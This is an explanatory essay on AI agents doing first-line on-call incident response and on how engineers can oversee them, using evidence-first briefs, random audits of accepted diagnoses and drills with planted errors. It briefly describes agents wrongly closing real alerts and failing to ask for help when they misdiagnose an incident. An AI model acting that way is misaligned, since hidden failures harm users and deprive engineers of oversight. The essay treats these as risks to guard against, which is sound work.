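Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first and page people only for new kinds of problem, because the usual system wastes people's attention. Teams set high alert thresholds to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small changes that may later become serious. An agent could investigate far more of these signals, closing false alarms and fixing what it can. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

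The Kiro team and Anthropic's software-testing team already let agents investigate first, so the main disagreement is about whether agents should also close alerts and make repairs on their own. An agent that wrongly closes an alert can leave a real failure unnoticed.

Surfing Complexity questions whether an agent will ask for help when it needs to. A model that mistakes a lost cache for high demand treats the incident as a familiar problem with an obvious fix, rather than one beyond its ability. Rules outside the model can require a page to an engineer, for example when a repair fails or users keep getting errors for a set time.

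Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent investigates the team's noisiest alert and posts its findings before an engineer looks. The team then counts how often the engineer reaches a different conclusion. The trial takes little effort, but seeing the agent's answer first may influence the engineer and make agreement misleadingly high. The engineer could instead write a conclusion before opening the agent's report. A noisy alert may also produce mostly false alarms, which reveal little about how well the agent diagnoses serious incidents, so the team could add past incidents with known causes.

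### A one-page brief, random audits and drills

An on-call engineer needs a short brief that puts the evidence first and the recommendation last. It should also include the strongest evidence against the recommendation. The example below uses the currency service incident, with an invented change record added:

| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Effect on users | The shop cannot convert prices |
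| Evidence | The Service has no endpoints (call 3), its selector requires env=production (call 4), and no Pod has that label (call 5) |
| Strongest counter-evidence | Someone added env=production to the selector four minutes before the errors began, so the selector may be wrong |
| Not checked | Whether the frontend uses the correct address |
| Fastest useful check | Read the reason given for the selector change |
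| Agent's recommendation | Add env=production to the Pods |
| How to undo it | Remove the label |

Each item should link to the full observation. In this example, the counter-evidence supports the diagnosis of a mismatch but not the proposed repair. An engineer who saw only the recommendation and an "Approve" button could easily miss that. Bi and colleagues, whose JustDiag agent reports alternatives and missing evidence, warn that too much trust in automated diagnoses could spread errors.

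The team should also audit a random sample of accepted diagnoses and closed alerts during working hours. If it examines only failed repairs, it will miss wrong diagnoses that happened to lead to a recovery. Suppose 9% of accepted diagnoses are wrong, as in the earlier example with a good reviewer model. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is:

1 − 0.91ⁿ

A sample of 10 has a 61% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 20 has an 85% chance. The auditor still has to recognise the error, so it helps to examine the raw data before reading the agent's conclusion.

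For drills, the team can give engineers a mix of sound briefs and copies with planted errors, much as it would to test a reviewer model. Some drills should provide only the alert and the telemetry, so that engineers also practise investigating.

No controlled study appears to have tested this complete set of practices on engineers who review agents' diagnoses. The available evidence covers parts of it:

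| Practice | What researchers or teams have tried |
|---|---|
| Put evidence before the recommendation | The nurse study tested explanations without recommendations, but not this order |
| Include the strongest counter-evidence | JustDiag reports conflicts and alternatives, but its tests did not measure whether engineers made better decisions |
| Form a view before reading the agent's | Experiments in other fields found less over-reliance |
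| Audit random accepted diagnoses | Wu's weekly reading found errors in one system, without a comparison group or random sampling |
| Run drills with planted errors | Wu tested automated checks this way, and Park and colleagues tested people on moral judgments |
| Investigate some incidents without the agent | Bainbridge recommended hands-on practice, and airlines use simulators, but its effect on incident diagnosis is unmeasured |
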